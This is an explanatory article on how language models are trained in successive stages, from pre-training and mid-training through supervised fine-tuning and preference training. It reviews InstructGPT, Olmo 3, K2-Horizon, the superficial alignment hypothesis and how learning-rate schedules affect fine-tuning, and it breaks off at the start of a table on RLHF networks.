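# Training language models in successive stages, and why alignment starts from an existing checkpoint

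## The stages of training and what passes between them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The model's tokenizer is the fixed scheme for cutting text into tokens. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, billions of numbers that start random and that training adjusts in small steps to improve the predictions.

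Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. If a machine fails or the training goes wrong, they can resume from the last good checkpoint. They can also use a checkpoint to start a new stage of training with different data and a different objective. Starting a stage from saved weights instead of random numbers is called initialising it from that checkpoint. Chat assistants are trained in a series of stages. A long first stage produces a model that can continue almost any text. Shorter stages then train it to answer questions, decline some of them and, in recent models, work through a problem at length before replying.

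### The four usual stages

Pre-training starts from random weights and uses web pages, code, scientific papers and whatever else the developer can collect. For a document with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ it lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. This is next-token prediction. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies the right answer at every position, and so the data can run to trillions of tokens.

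A pretrained model is good at continuing text, which isn't quite the same as being good at answering. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. They picked the example to make this point. GPT-3 produced a list of further story prompts, which is a sensible guess about what follows such a sentence on a web page.

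Mid-training keeps the pre-training objective but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data, with more mathematics, code, long documents and, increasingly, worked examples of the tasks that come later. The name is fairly new. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes a fully open model family, still treated its specialised data as part of the "annealing phase of pretraining", the period when the learning rate (the size of each weight update) is lowered. Because the objective stays the same, the boundary between pre-training and mid-training is partly a matter of convention. The base model is the checkpoint at the end of both stages, before any stage devoted to instructions or preferences.

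Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, uses pairs of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ that somebody wants the model to imitate. The loss is again a sum of log-probabilities, now over the tokens of the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

So the arithmetic hardly changes from pre-training. When the prompts are instructions, people also call this stage instruction tuning.

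The alignment stage replaces examples to copy with judgements of outputs. In its reinforcement-learning form the model writes a response, something gives the response a score $r(x,y)$, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, meaning the model viewed as a distribution over responses. Practical versions add a penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint. If the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of responses, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the score comes from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains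 on pairs of a better and a worse response.

The word "alignment" is used in broader and narrower senses. Ouyang and colleagues write that they align their models to the "demonstrations and preferences" of the people they hired, which makes SFT a part of alignment. That usage is reasonable, since a demonstration conveys what somebody wants just as a comparison does. From here on, however, "alignment stage" means only training on judgements of outputs. This definition depends on the training method rather than its purpose, so it includes rewarding correct algebra but, slightly oddly, excludes copying a polite refusal. The reason for defining it this way is that a judgement needs an output to judge, and that output has to come from an existing model.

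### The chain written out

Let $\theta_0$ be the random starting weights. Stage $i$ has a dataset $D_i$ and an objective $\mathcal{L}_i$, and

$$\theta_i = \mathrm{Train}(\theta_{i-1};\, D_i,\, \mathcal{L}_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

Data from an earlier stage can affect a later stage only by changing the weights, unless the developers mix some of that data back in.

Each stage of training passes its weights to the next, along with the architecture and the tokenizer, because a weight means something only in its place in the network. If token 5,000 stood for a different string, the row of numbers that represents it would be noise at best. Ouyang and colleagues therefore use the GPT-3 architecture and tokenizer for every model they train. Some parts can change between stages. To build a reward model, they replace the last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces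 a single number. Developers also lengthen the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, by changing a constant in the formula for token positions, which doesn't alter the shape of any weight matrix.

Other parts of the training state usually start afresh. The optimiser, the rule that turns each error signal into a weight update, typically keeps running averages for every weight, and these describe the old data and objective. The learning rate follows a schedule that has often brought it down to a small value by the end of a stage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models, the largest of which the team pre-trained in two phases. For phase two they loaded only the weights, discarded the optimiser state, and raised the learning rate over 1,000 steps from a ten-thousandth of its peak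 back to the full value. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of phase one and 1.10 over the first hundred steps of phase two, then fell to 0.98 by the end. The data mix also changed between the phases, so the jump does not show that the restart did damage, and the team warn against comparing the two loss levels directly.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps, and their diagram of those steps is still how most people picture the process. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do the labelling. In step one, the contractors wrote responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on those responses. In step two, the contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. In step three, the fine-tuned model generated responses to new prompts, and the researchers used a reinforcement-learning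 algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to train it to get higher scores from the reward model.

The main text has both later steps start from the SFT model. The appendix is messier:

| Model | Training data | Starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12,725 prompts with written responses, 16 passes | GPT-3 |
| Reward model | 33,207 prompts, each with a ranking of 4 to 9 responses | A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3, already fine-tuned on public language tasks |
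| Starting point for RL | The same written responses, 2 passes, plus 10% pre-training data | GPT-3 |
| InstructGPT | 31,144 prompts without responses, plus pre-training text | The two-pass SFT model |

The SFT model in the comparisons and the checkpoint from which InstructGPT began reinforcement learning came from separate fine-tuning runs of GPT-3. The researchers made the second run shorter and mixed in pre-training text, which they found helped the later stage. They started the reward model from an unrelated branch "mostly for historical reasons", and got similar results when they started it from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model. They used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters.

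The kind of data changes at each step too. For SFT somebody has to write every response, and most of the prompts (11,295 of them) came from the contractors as well. For the reward model somebody only has to rank. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, between 6 and 36 for each prompt, and for a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

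where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead in score. For the last step nobody writes or ranks anything. The prompts all came from OpenAI's customers, and the policy went through 256,000 episodes of one prompt, one response and one score, which works out at about eight tries per prompt.

Pre-training takes far more compute than the later stages. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. The 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9, or 0.13% of that, and the reinforcement learning took 60, about 1.6%. Even so, the contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size. The comparison somewhat favors InstructGPT because the test prompts came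 from the same source as its training prompts, but the researchers saw much the same result on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

Even in 2022, later stages of training fed back into earlier ones. Most of the customer prompts came from people trying earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, and those models had been trained on contractors' demonstrations. The team needed prompts written by the contractors to get started, because customers rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3. Judged by validation loss, the SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, but more passes improved both their reward model scores and people's ratings. The researchers therefore used the reward model to choose which SFT checkpoint to keep. They note that one can repeat steps two and three indefinitely, collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, although most of their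 own comparisons came from SFT models.

### Chains of 2025 and 2026

Leading commercial developers publish little about their training pipelines. The detailed accounts come from groups that release everything. Those groups' models are probably a fair guide to how training is currently structured, but a poor guide to its scale.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents two models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The base model is trained in three stages: pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion, and training on another 50 or 100 billion (depending on the model's size) to extend the context window. For the larger model, the team did mid-training in two parallel runs and then merged the weights. Training then splits into three branches, each starting from the base model. Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning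 before it answers, goes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, goes through the same three kinds of training with different data. Olmo 3 RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and goes straight to reinforcement learning, so that researchers can study how the base model's data affects that stage.

The Olmo 3 team reports that its 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. The base model took 47 of those days, including a day and a half of mid-training and roughly one day of context extension. The other nine days went on SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Much of that time was spent on repeated runs. For example, the team ran SFT four times with different learning rates, then evaluated and merged the results. After the first release, they continued the best reinforcement-learning run for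 another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think. That extension alone used about 12% as much GPU time as pre-training. This figure isn't directly comparable with InstructGPT's 1.6%, because GPU time is a rougher measure than operations, and reinforcement learning tends to leave chips idle more often. Still, for models of this kind, the compute used after pre-training is no longer negligible, as it was assumed to be in 2022.

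The K2 Team describe their process as a sequence of stages, "each starting from the checkpoint produced by the previous one", which is the formal chain in words. Their largest model has 375 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for any one token, and its chain has a good many links:

| Link | Starts from | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, phase 1 | Random weights | 7.05 trillion tokens |
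| Pre-training, phase 2 | End of phase 1 | 8.05 trillion tokens, new mix |
| Mid-training 1 | Average of four late checkpoints | 1.09 trillion tokens, 32k context |
| Mid-training 2 | Mid-training 1 | 0.50 trillion tokens, 128k context |
| Mid-training 3 | Mid-training 2 | 0.12 trillion tokens, 512k context |
| Mid-training 4 | Mid-training 3 | 0.20 trillion tokens, 512k context |
| Reinforcement learning, five separate runs | Mid-training 4 | Tasks from one domain per run |
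| Merge | The five resulting models | None |
| SFT | The merged model | 0.33 trillion tokens |

Two of these steps don't fit the formula, which has each stage start from exactly one checkpoint. Mid-training starts from an average of several checkpoints, and the merge combines five sets of weights in a few minutes with no training. The formula can cover both if a stage may start from a function of one or more earlier checkpoints, which makes the chain a graph with branches and joins. This kind of merging works on models that share an architecture and a recent ancestor, as these five do.

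More surprisingly, SFT comes last, after reinforcement learning. Tests of the merged model showed remaining gaps, such as trouble with unfamiliar formats for agent tasks (tasks in which the model acts through tools over many steps), and the team used demonstrations to fill them directly. The team trained its smaller models differently. The 32-billion-parameter model gets no reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model gets a short preference stage after SFT to stop it from falling into repetitive loops. The smallest model gets no SFT. Its four rounds of reinforcement learning alternate between mathematics and code, because training on mathematics alone left too little variety in its outputs.

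The names of the stages now cover a wider range of training than they once did. InstructGPT's demonstrations come to roughly six million tokens, based on the average lengths Ouyang and colleagues report, and people wrote the responses. The SFT data in *K2-Horizon* is more than fifty thousand times larger, other language models generated most of it, and the training recipe is nearly the same as in the last mid-training stage. Instruction data is also introduced earlier. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and reasoning traces into mid-training to prepare for later stages. The K2 Team include agent transcripts from the first mid-training stage onward, already in the model's chat template, the fixed markers that show who is speaking and where a turn ends. They don't compare their intermediate checkpoints with other developers' base models because, they say, theirs would have an unfair advantage.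 A base model of 2026 can therefore have been trained on a great many instructions and answers before any stage called instruction tuning, whereas the GPT-3 in the frog story had been trained only on those that happen to appear on the internet.

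## What the base model already holds and what instruction tuning adds

In the usual account, pre-training gives a model its knowledge and skills, and instruction tuning gets the model to use them when someone asks a question. This is clearly right as a loose description. A stricter version, in which fine-tuning adds little except a style of response, has had supporters and critics since 2023, and they disagree partly about what should count as a skill.

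### A base model and a bare question

Given a prompt such as "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?", a base model might well continue with "How do I get red wine out of a carpet? Can I wash silk by hand?", since questions like this often appear in lists of household queries. It might instead continue as the person asking ("I tried ironing it and made it worse"), then write a stranger's reply and the person's thanks. Or it might answer the question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four things that untuned models tend to do with an instruction: repeat it, add further questions, supply more context, or answer in a way people find incoherent or unhelpful.

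None of this is a malfunction. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching how often each continuation really occurs. If $q$ is the question, $c$ a continuation and $d$ the kind of document that $q$ came from, the best possible prediction is

$$p(c \mid q) = \sum_d p(d \mid q)\, p(c \mid q, d).$$

A bare question gives little information about $d$, so the model spreads its probability over question lists, forum posts, exam papers and other kinds of text. Suppose an answer comes next a quarter of the time. A model that gives answers a probability of 0.25 has an average loss of 0.56 on the choice between answering and not answering. A model that gives them 0.99 has an average loss of about 3.5, because in three cases out of four its loss is $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$. Pre-training would push this second, more helpful model back towards 0.25.

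A base model may write both sides of a conversation because it is trained to predict every speaker's words in a transcript, and nothing in the loss identifies one speaker as the model.

A few extra words in the prompt can change a base model's output considerably, because they change $p(d \mid q)$. Lin and colleagues found that putting the instruction into a plain template with Markdown headings was enough to get answers from base models fairly consistently. The models could already produce answers but didn't do so by default.

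### Supervised fine-tuning, step by step

Fine-tuning changes the default. Developers first put each example into a chat template, which gives every message a role. The RLHF Book chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* describes the three traditional roles: system (for standing instructions), user and assistant. The wax question becomes a user turn, and a person's written answer becomes the assistant turn. The result is still a single sequence of tokens, which the network processes as it would a web page. When someone uses the finished model, the template also adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, so that the most likely continuation is an answer. Different developers use different markers, so a model needs the template it was tuned with.

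The SFT loss covers only the response, so the training software masks the question, leaving its tokens out of the sum. The question still affects every prediction because it is part of the context $x_{<t}$. For conversations with several turns, developers commonly either score only the last assistant turn or score all the assistant turns and mask the user's.

To see what an update does, let $z_v$ be the network's raw score for token $v$, before it turns the scores into probabilities. At a position where the example has token $y_t$, gradient descent pushes $z_v$ in proportion to

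$$\mathbb{1}[v = y_t] - p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t}).$$

Suppose the written answer begins "Let the wax harden, then scrape it off with a blunt knife." If the base model gives "Let" a probability of 0.02, training pushes the score of "Let" up by 0.98. It pushes the score of "How" down by 0.3, because the model had given "How" a probability of 0.3 as the start of another question. After "with a blunt", the model may already give "knife" a probability of 0.97, so the push is only 0.03. The training signal is therefore strongest where the model gave the example's next word a low probability, which in a typical example is in the opening, the layout and the ending.

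Instruction tuning also has to teach the model when to stop. A base model has learned a token that marks the end of a document, but a document seldom ends after one answer. In fine-tuning, each response ends with an end-of-turn marker that the model learns to predict, and the software that runs the model stops when this marker appears. Without it, the model could give a good answer and then go on to write another question. The marker can be the end-of-document token, but some developers add a new one so that the old meaning doesn't interfere.

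Developers also use a lower learning rate in SFT than in pre-training, usually by one to two orders of magnitude, according to the chapter. The OLMo 2 models had a peak rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pre-training and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT. Olmo 3 used a higher SFT rate, between $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $8 \times 10^{-5}$, partly because its training software packs several examples into each sequence, which makes the batches larger and the gradient estimates less noisy.

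After instruction tuning, the model responds to the wax prompt with the answer about the knife and then stops. RLHF Book shows this change in a small exercise that fine-tunes the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on human-written examples and prints its responses every 50 updates. At step 0, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred more updates, it gives short answers to the same prompts and stops.

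### The superficial alignment hypothesis

A few hundred small updates seem too few to teach a model much about household stains or any other subject. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They use "alignment" to mean all training after pre-training, including SFT. If they are right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

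"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. The researchers took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They varied the topics as much as they could and kept the answers in one helpful tone. They trained the model for 15 passes over the data, then chose a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth passes by looking at its responses to 50 held-out prompts, because the model's loss on held-out text didn't predict the quality of its responses.

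Crowd workers compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. LIMA's response was rated as good or better in 46% of cases against Claude, 58% against Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA, which was fine-tuned on a thousand examples, to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset.

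The test suited the hypothesis, however, because the prompts were requests for things like travel plans, advice and stories, where tone and layout matter a lot, and none of the comparisons measured whether an answer was correct. LIMA's safety was also less consistent. Its training set had 13 examples of partly or fully refusing a request, and it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

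The careful selection may not have mattered as much as the small number of examples. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues took two standard instruction datasets and kept the 1,000 examples with the longest responses. Models of 7 and 13 billion parameters tuned on these consistently beat models tuned on more carefully chosen sets, with GPT-4 and PaLM-2 as judges. This supports the idea that a thousand examples are enough, though judges that favor long answers would produce the same result.

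Lin and colleagues examined the effect of tuning on responses token by token. They had a tuned model write an answer, always choosing its most likely token. At every position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. Across 1,000 examples with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. In three pairs of models of this size, only 5 to 7% of the tokens fell outside the top three. These were mostly words such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "cannot", while the facts in an answer were mostly tokens that the base model would have chosen anyway. The two models agreed more as the response went on.

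If tuning changes so little, a prompt might replace it. The team's method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three fixed examples before each question. The example answers acknowledge the question, list the details and close with a summary and any warnings. The team tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions from nine datasets, with answers scored for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. On strong base models, URIAL matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, tuned with SFT, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, tuned with SFT and RLHF.

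It is easy to read too much into the token counts, though. At each position, the base model was given everything the tuned model had written so far, so it never had to get to that point on its own. A few tokens can also matter more than all the others. At 6%, a 200-token answer has twelve shifted tokens, and if one of them is the "cannot" that begins a refusal, it changes what the rest of the answer is about. Lin and colleagues count such words as style, which they are in a sense, but a user who has been refused may consider the difference substantive.

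### Where more examples keep helping

A year later came a test with right and wrong answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, code, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. If a small set were enough, the scores should have levelled off early. Instead they followed a power law,

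$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $P$ is performance, $D$ the number of examples and $b$ a fitted constant. With $b = 4$, for instance, ten times the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. No such law can hold for ever, as accuracy stops at 100%, but there was no plateau within the range they tried.

They also compared two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K's test problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. They then had GPT-4o choose between the two models' answers, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study. It chose the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time. The kind of preference test that had supported the hypothesis therefore favored the less accurate model. On the multi-step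 questions, GPT-4o's choices agreed with the accuracy figures, which suggests that the reliability of preference tests depends on the task.

These results don't quite settle whether fine-tuning teaches a skill or brings out one the model already has. If a thousand examples triple a model's score, it could have learned to reason through word problems, or it could haveha the ability already and learned when to use it. The team tried to separate the two explanations by having GPT-4o classify the errors. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict, but reasoning errors kept falling all the way to the full training set. The team also found that total errors track reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors, with $r^2$ values of 0.98 and 0.93 for mathematics. The continued fall in reasoning errors is better evidence than this difference,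 which is small and apparently based on four amounts of training data.

Their test of new knowledge is harder to interpret. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after the model's training data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, and after fine-tuning on multi-step questions it answered 32%. The fine-tuning questions contained no later news, so the gain must have come from better use of what the model already held, or from better guessing. The researchers also report that a model tuned this way learns and uses new facts better when given them.

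The gains also continue past 10,000 examples. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 400,000 mathematics examples. Its mathematics scores rose throughout, but its scores on other kinds of reasoning fluctuated and sometimes fell. Repeating the same examples had a similar effect. With 100,000 examples, mathematics scores improved up to about eight passes, while scores on the other tasks peaked at two to four.

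Another line of criticism concerns where in the network the change takes place. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain by retraining only its last layer, which turns internal activity into token scores. Retraining that layer reproduced the tuned model's safety behaviour and avoidance of toxic language, but fell short of the tuned model on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods.

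### Measuring adaptation in bits

By this point people were using "superficial" to mean few examples, few changed weights, or no changed weights at all. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all three on one scale, the length of a computer program. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

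$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can use the model. The hypothesis then says that for many hard tasks this number is small once the program has a pretrained model to call on.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. The team built three kinds. One contains a prompt, one contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering, and one contains a small set of extra weights. They used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples to roughly $-\log_2 p_\theta(\text{text})$ bits. Text that the model already assigns a high probability therefore adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the length measures how much information has to be added to the model.

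With an empty prompt, none of the three base models tested solved more than 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of around 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. A 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter model's English-to-French score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

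The researchers then compared checkpoints from different points in the chain. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the best GSM8K score from random weights was 1.1%, whatever program length they tried. The pretrained checkpoint reached 67.6% with a program of about 5 million bits. After all the later training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. This suggests that pre-training makes a skill attainable and the later stages shorten the program needed to reach it. The researchers point out that both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, the other model in this comparison, had seen GSM8K's training problems in those later stages, so part of the drop in program length may come from practice on those problems.

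Critics found that scores keep rising with more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that any claim that adaptation is superficial has to specify a score, because reaching 72 per cent may take half a kilobyte and the next few points may take vastly more. They also see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what the last layer can supply, and they show that retraining this layer gives longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives. These are fair replies, but they make the hypothesis much milder than the 2023 version. They don't name a length or a score at which adaptation stops being superficial, because they can't find a principled one. At the top of the range, adaptation plainly isn't superficial. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, and its GSM8K score levelled off only at about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight. Shorter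 programs may exist, but nobody has found them. Even a short program can be hard to find, and the measure leaves out the work of finding it.

For most practical purposes, the two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that models learn format quickly, within a hundred examples or a few hundred bytes, and that a better base model gives a better tuned one. In Raghavendra and colleagues' curves, the ranking of the base models never changed as the data grew. The camps still disagree about the slow gains that come after the model has learned format. Those gains depend heavily on what the base model was trained on.

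### Mid-training as a bridge

If fine-tuning works mainly with what it finds, developers can do part of the job earlier. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, tested this with models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Each saw 128 billion tokens in total. The control saw only C4, a collection of ordinary web text, while for the others the researchers mixed in something more specialised from a certain point onwards. They then fine-tuned every model on the same four datasets. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on held-out examples after fine-tuning was as follows (lower is better):

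| Fine-tuning data | Web text only | 20% code | 12% mathematics | 5% instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 2.174 | 1.888 | 2.175 | 2.174 |
| GSM8K | 0.942 | 0.927 | 0.851 | 0.942 |
| LIMA | 3.316 | 3.315 | 3.310 | 3.316 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 1.858 | 1.873 | 1.876 | 1.856 |

Adding code or mathematics to the training data helps with tasks in the same domain and has very little effect on others. The gain was larger when the added data's word frequencies were closer to those of the fine-tuning set. Switching entirely to specialised data near the end did worse than mixing it with web text, both on the new task and on web text afterwards.

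The researchers explain this with a bound on forgetting. Let $J_P$ be the loss on pre-training text and $J_T$ the loss on the fine-tuning data. After $K$ steps of size $\eta$ from a starting checkpoint $\theta_0$,

$$J_P(\theta_K) - J_P(\theta_0) \le -\eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle \nabla J_P(\theta_k), \nabla J_T(\theta_k) \rangle + L_P\, \eta\, \big(J_T(\theta_0) - J_T^\star\big).$$

Here $J_T^\star$ is the lowest loss possible on the new data, and $L_P$ limits how sharply the pre-training loss can curve. The sum measures how closely the two objectives align. The last term is the distance that fine-tuning still has to cover. This distance is smaller for a checkpoint that starts nearer the target, so the bound allows less forgetting. An upper bound can't show that less forgetting actually happens, but the measurements agree in the clearest case. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the loss on web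 text was 3.018 for the model already trained on mathematics and 3.134 for the control.

Timing also mattered in their experiments with code. A large share of code worked well if it was introduced early, but a smaller share was better if it was introduced late. Adding more code late couldn't make up for the delay.

The column for instructions is oddly flat, given how many developers now put instructions into mid-training. One reason may be that the mix contained too few of them. It began about two-thirds of the way through training and, at 5%, supplied a little over 2 billion tokens of instructions, whereas the code mix began after 12.6 billion tokens and supplied around 23 billion tokens of code. Loss is also a poor measure of whether a model follows instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports studies in which instructions made up as little as 1%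 of the training samples and still reduced the amount of instruction tuning a model needed later.

Such mixes make "base model" a matter of degree. Tu and colleagues list Stack Exchange, which also supplied 400 of LIMA's 1,000 examples, as a mid-training source, and some base models now answer many bare questions outright. It therefore matters which checkpoint an experiment starts from. Vergara-Browne and colleagues took most of their measurements on checkpoints from the end of the first training stage, before mid-training, but many other comparisons start from whatever checkpoint the developer released as the base model.

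### Too much pre-training, and the learning rate

Qi and colleagues avoided the problem of released checkpoints by training more than 100 models of their own, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, and varying one stage at a time. After pre-training on educational web text, most of the models were trained further on mathematical text and then went through SFT on mathematics problems. Some then went through reinforcement learning on more of these problems.

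The extra stage had the largest effect. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens scored 6.0% on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K after SFT alone. Training it on 50 billion tokens of mathematical text before the same SFT raised the score to 19.3%. Replacing 8 billion of those tokens with ordinary web text, to limit forgetting, raised it to 21.0%. The researchers recommend a small proportion of such "replay", but the best amount is uncertain because both 1.6 billion and 16 billion tokens of web text did worse than none.

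Additional general pre-training helped much less after a certain point. A common rule of thumb, the Chinchilla ratio, is that training compute is used most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often go far beyond this, which is called over-training, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a big one. In *EvoLM*'s 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy on mathematics after SFT (by majority vote over 16 attempts) was 8% with 20 billion tokens of pre-training, 15% with 80 billion and 17% with 320 billion. Several scores on other kinds of reasoning fell once pre-training went past 160 billion tokens. A larger model helped only when there was enough data. At 80 billion tokens the 4-billion-parameter model was slightly behind the smaller one, but at 160 billion it was far ahead, with 26.4% against 14.2%.

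Springer and colleagues made a stronger claim earlier in 2025, that heavily over-trained models become harder to fine-tune. The EvoLM results partly support it. Returns from more pretraining clearly diminish, and the models lose some performance on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. On the fine-tuned task itself, a few measures dipped slightly between 80 and 160 billion tokens, but accuracy was highest at 320 billion.

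The length of pre-training may be less of a problem than the way it ends. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which improves the base model's scores. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, asked whether it also improves the model that comes out of SFT. They pre-trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with several schedules, one of which kept the rate constant after a short warm-up. They then fine-tuned each model with a wide range of learning rates and kept the best result. The table gives the constant schedule's average score in points relative to the best schedule with decay:

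| Model and training | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens plus 500 billion of mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The order reverses after SFT every time. In the fourth row, the schedule with a constant learning rate in pre-training and decay in mid-training gave the best model before SFT, but ended up 2.5 points behind the fully constant schedule afterward.

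They attribute this to the sharpness of the loss around the final weights, measured by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up how steeply the loss curves along each weight. In the 1-billion-parameter runs, decay left the models in regions two to three times as sharp. In a sharp region, a small change to the weights raises the original loss a lot, so fine-tuning can change them less before it does damage. Sharper checkpoints tended to score lower after SFT, with a correlation of −0.71, though over only a handful of schedules.

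One point is a small margin, and no one has yet shown that a constant rate helps at the scale of commercial models. These experiments also stop at SFT, so they don't show whether the advantage lasts through preference training or reinforcement learning. Even so, they suggest that the usual practice of picking the best-scoring checkpoint after each stage need not produce the best final model, because benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a checkpoint will respond to further training. Yano and colleagues suggest that developers who release base models should release versions trained without decay for other people to fine-tune.

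## How preference training depends on the checkpoint it starts from

RLHF uses the SFT checkpoint in several places. The SFT model generates the responses that people compare, and its weights usually initialize the policy, the frozen reference model and the reward model. A fault in the checkpoint can therefore affect the alignment stage in more than one way.

### One checkpoint, several copies

People can only judge the responses they see. If the SFT model never produces a clarifying question, nobody can rank one above a hasty answer, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score one when the policy later produces it.

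The other uses are copies of the weights. The table follows the standard recipe as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, summarise it, with the value model from Ouyang and colleagues:

| Network | What it does | Usual starting weights | Do its weights change during RL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes responses | SFT checkpoint | Yes |
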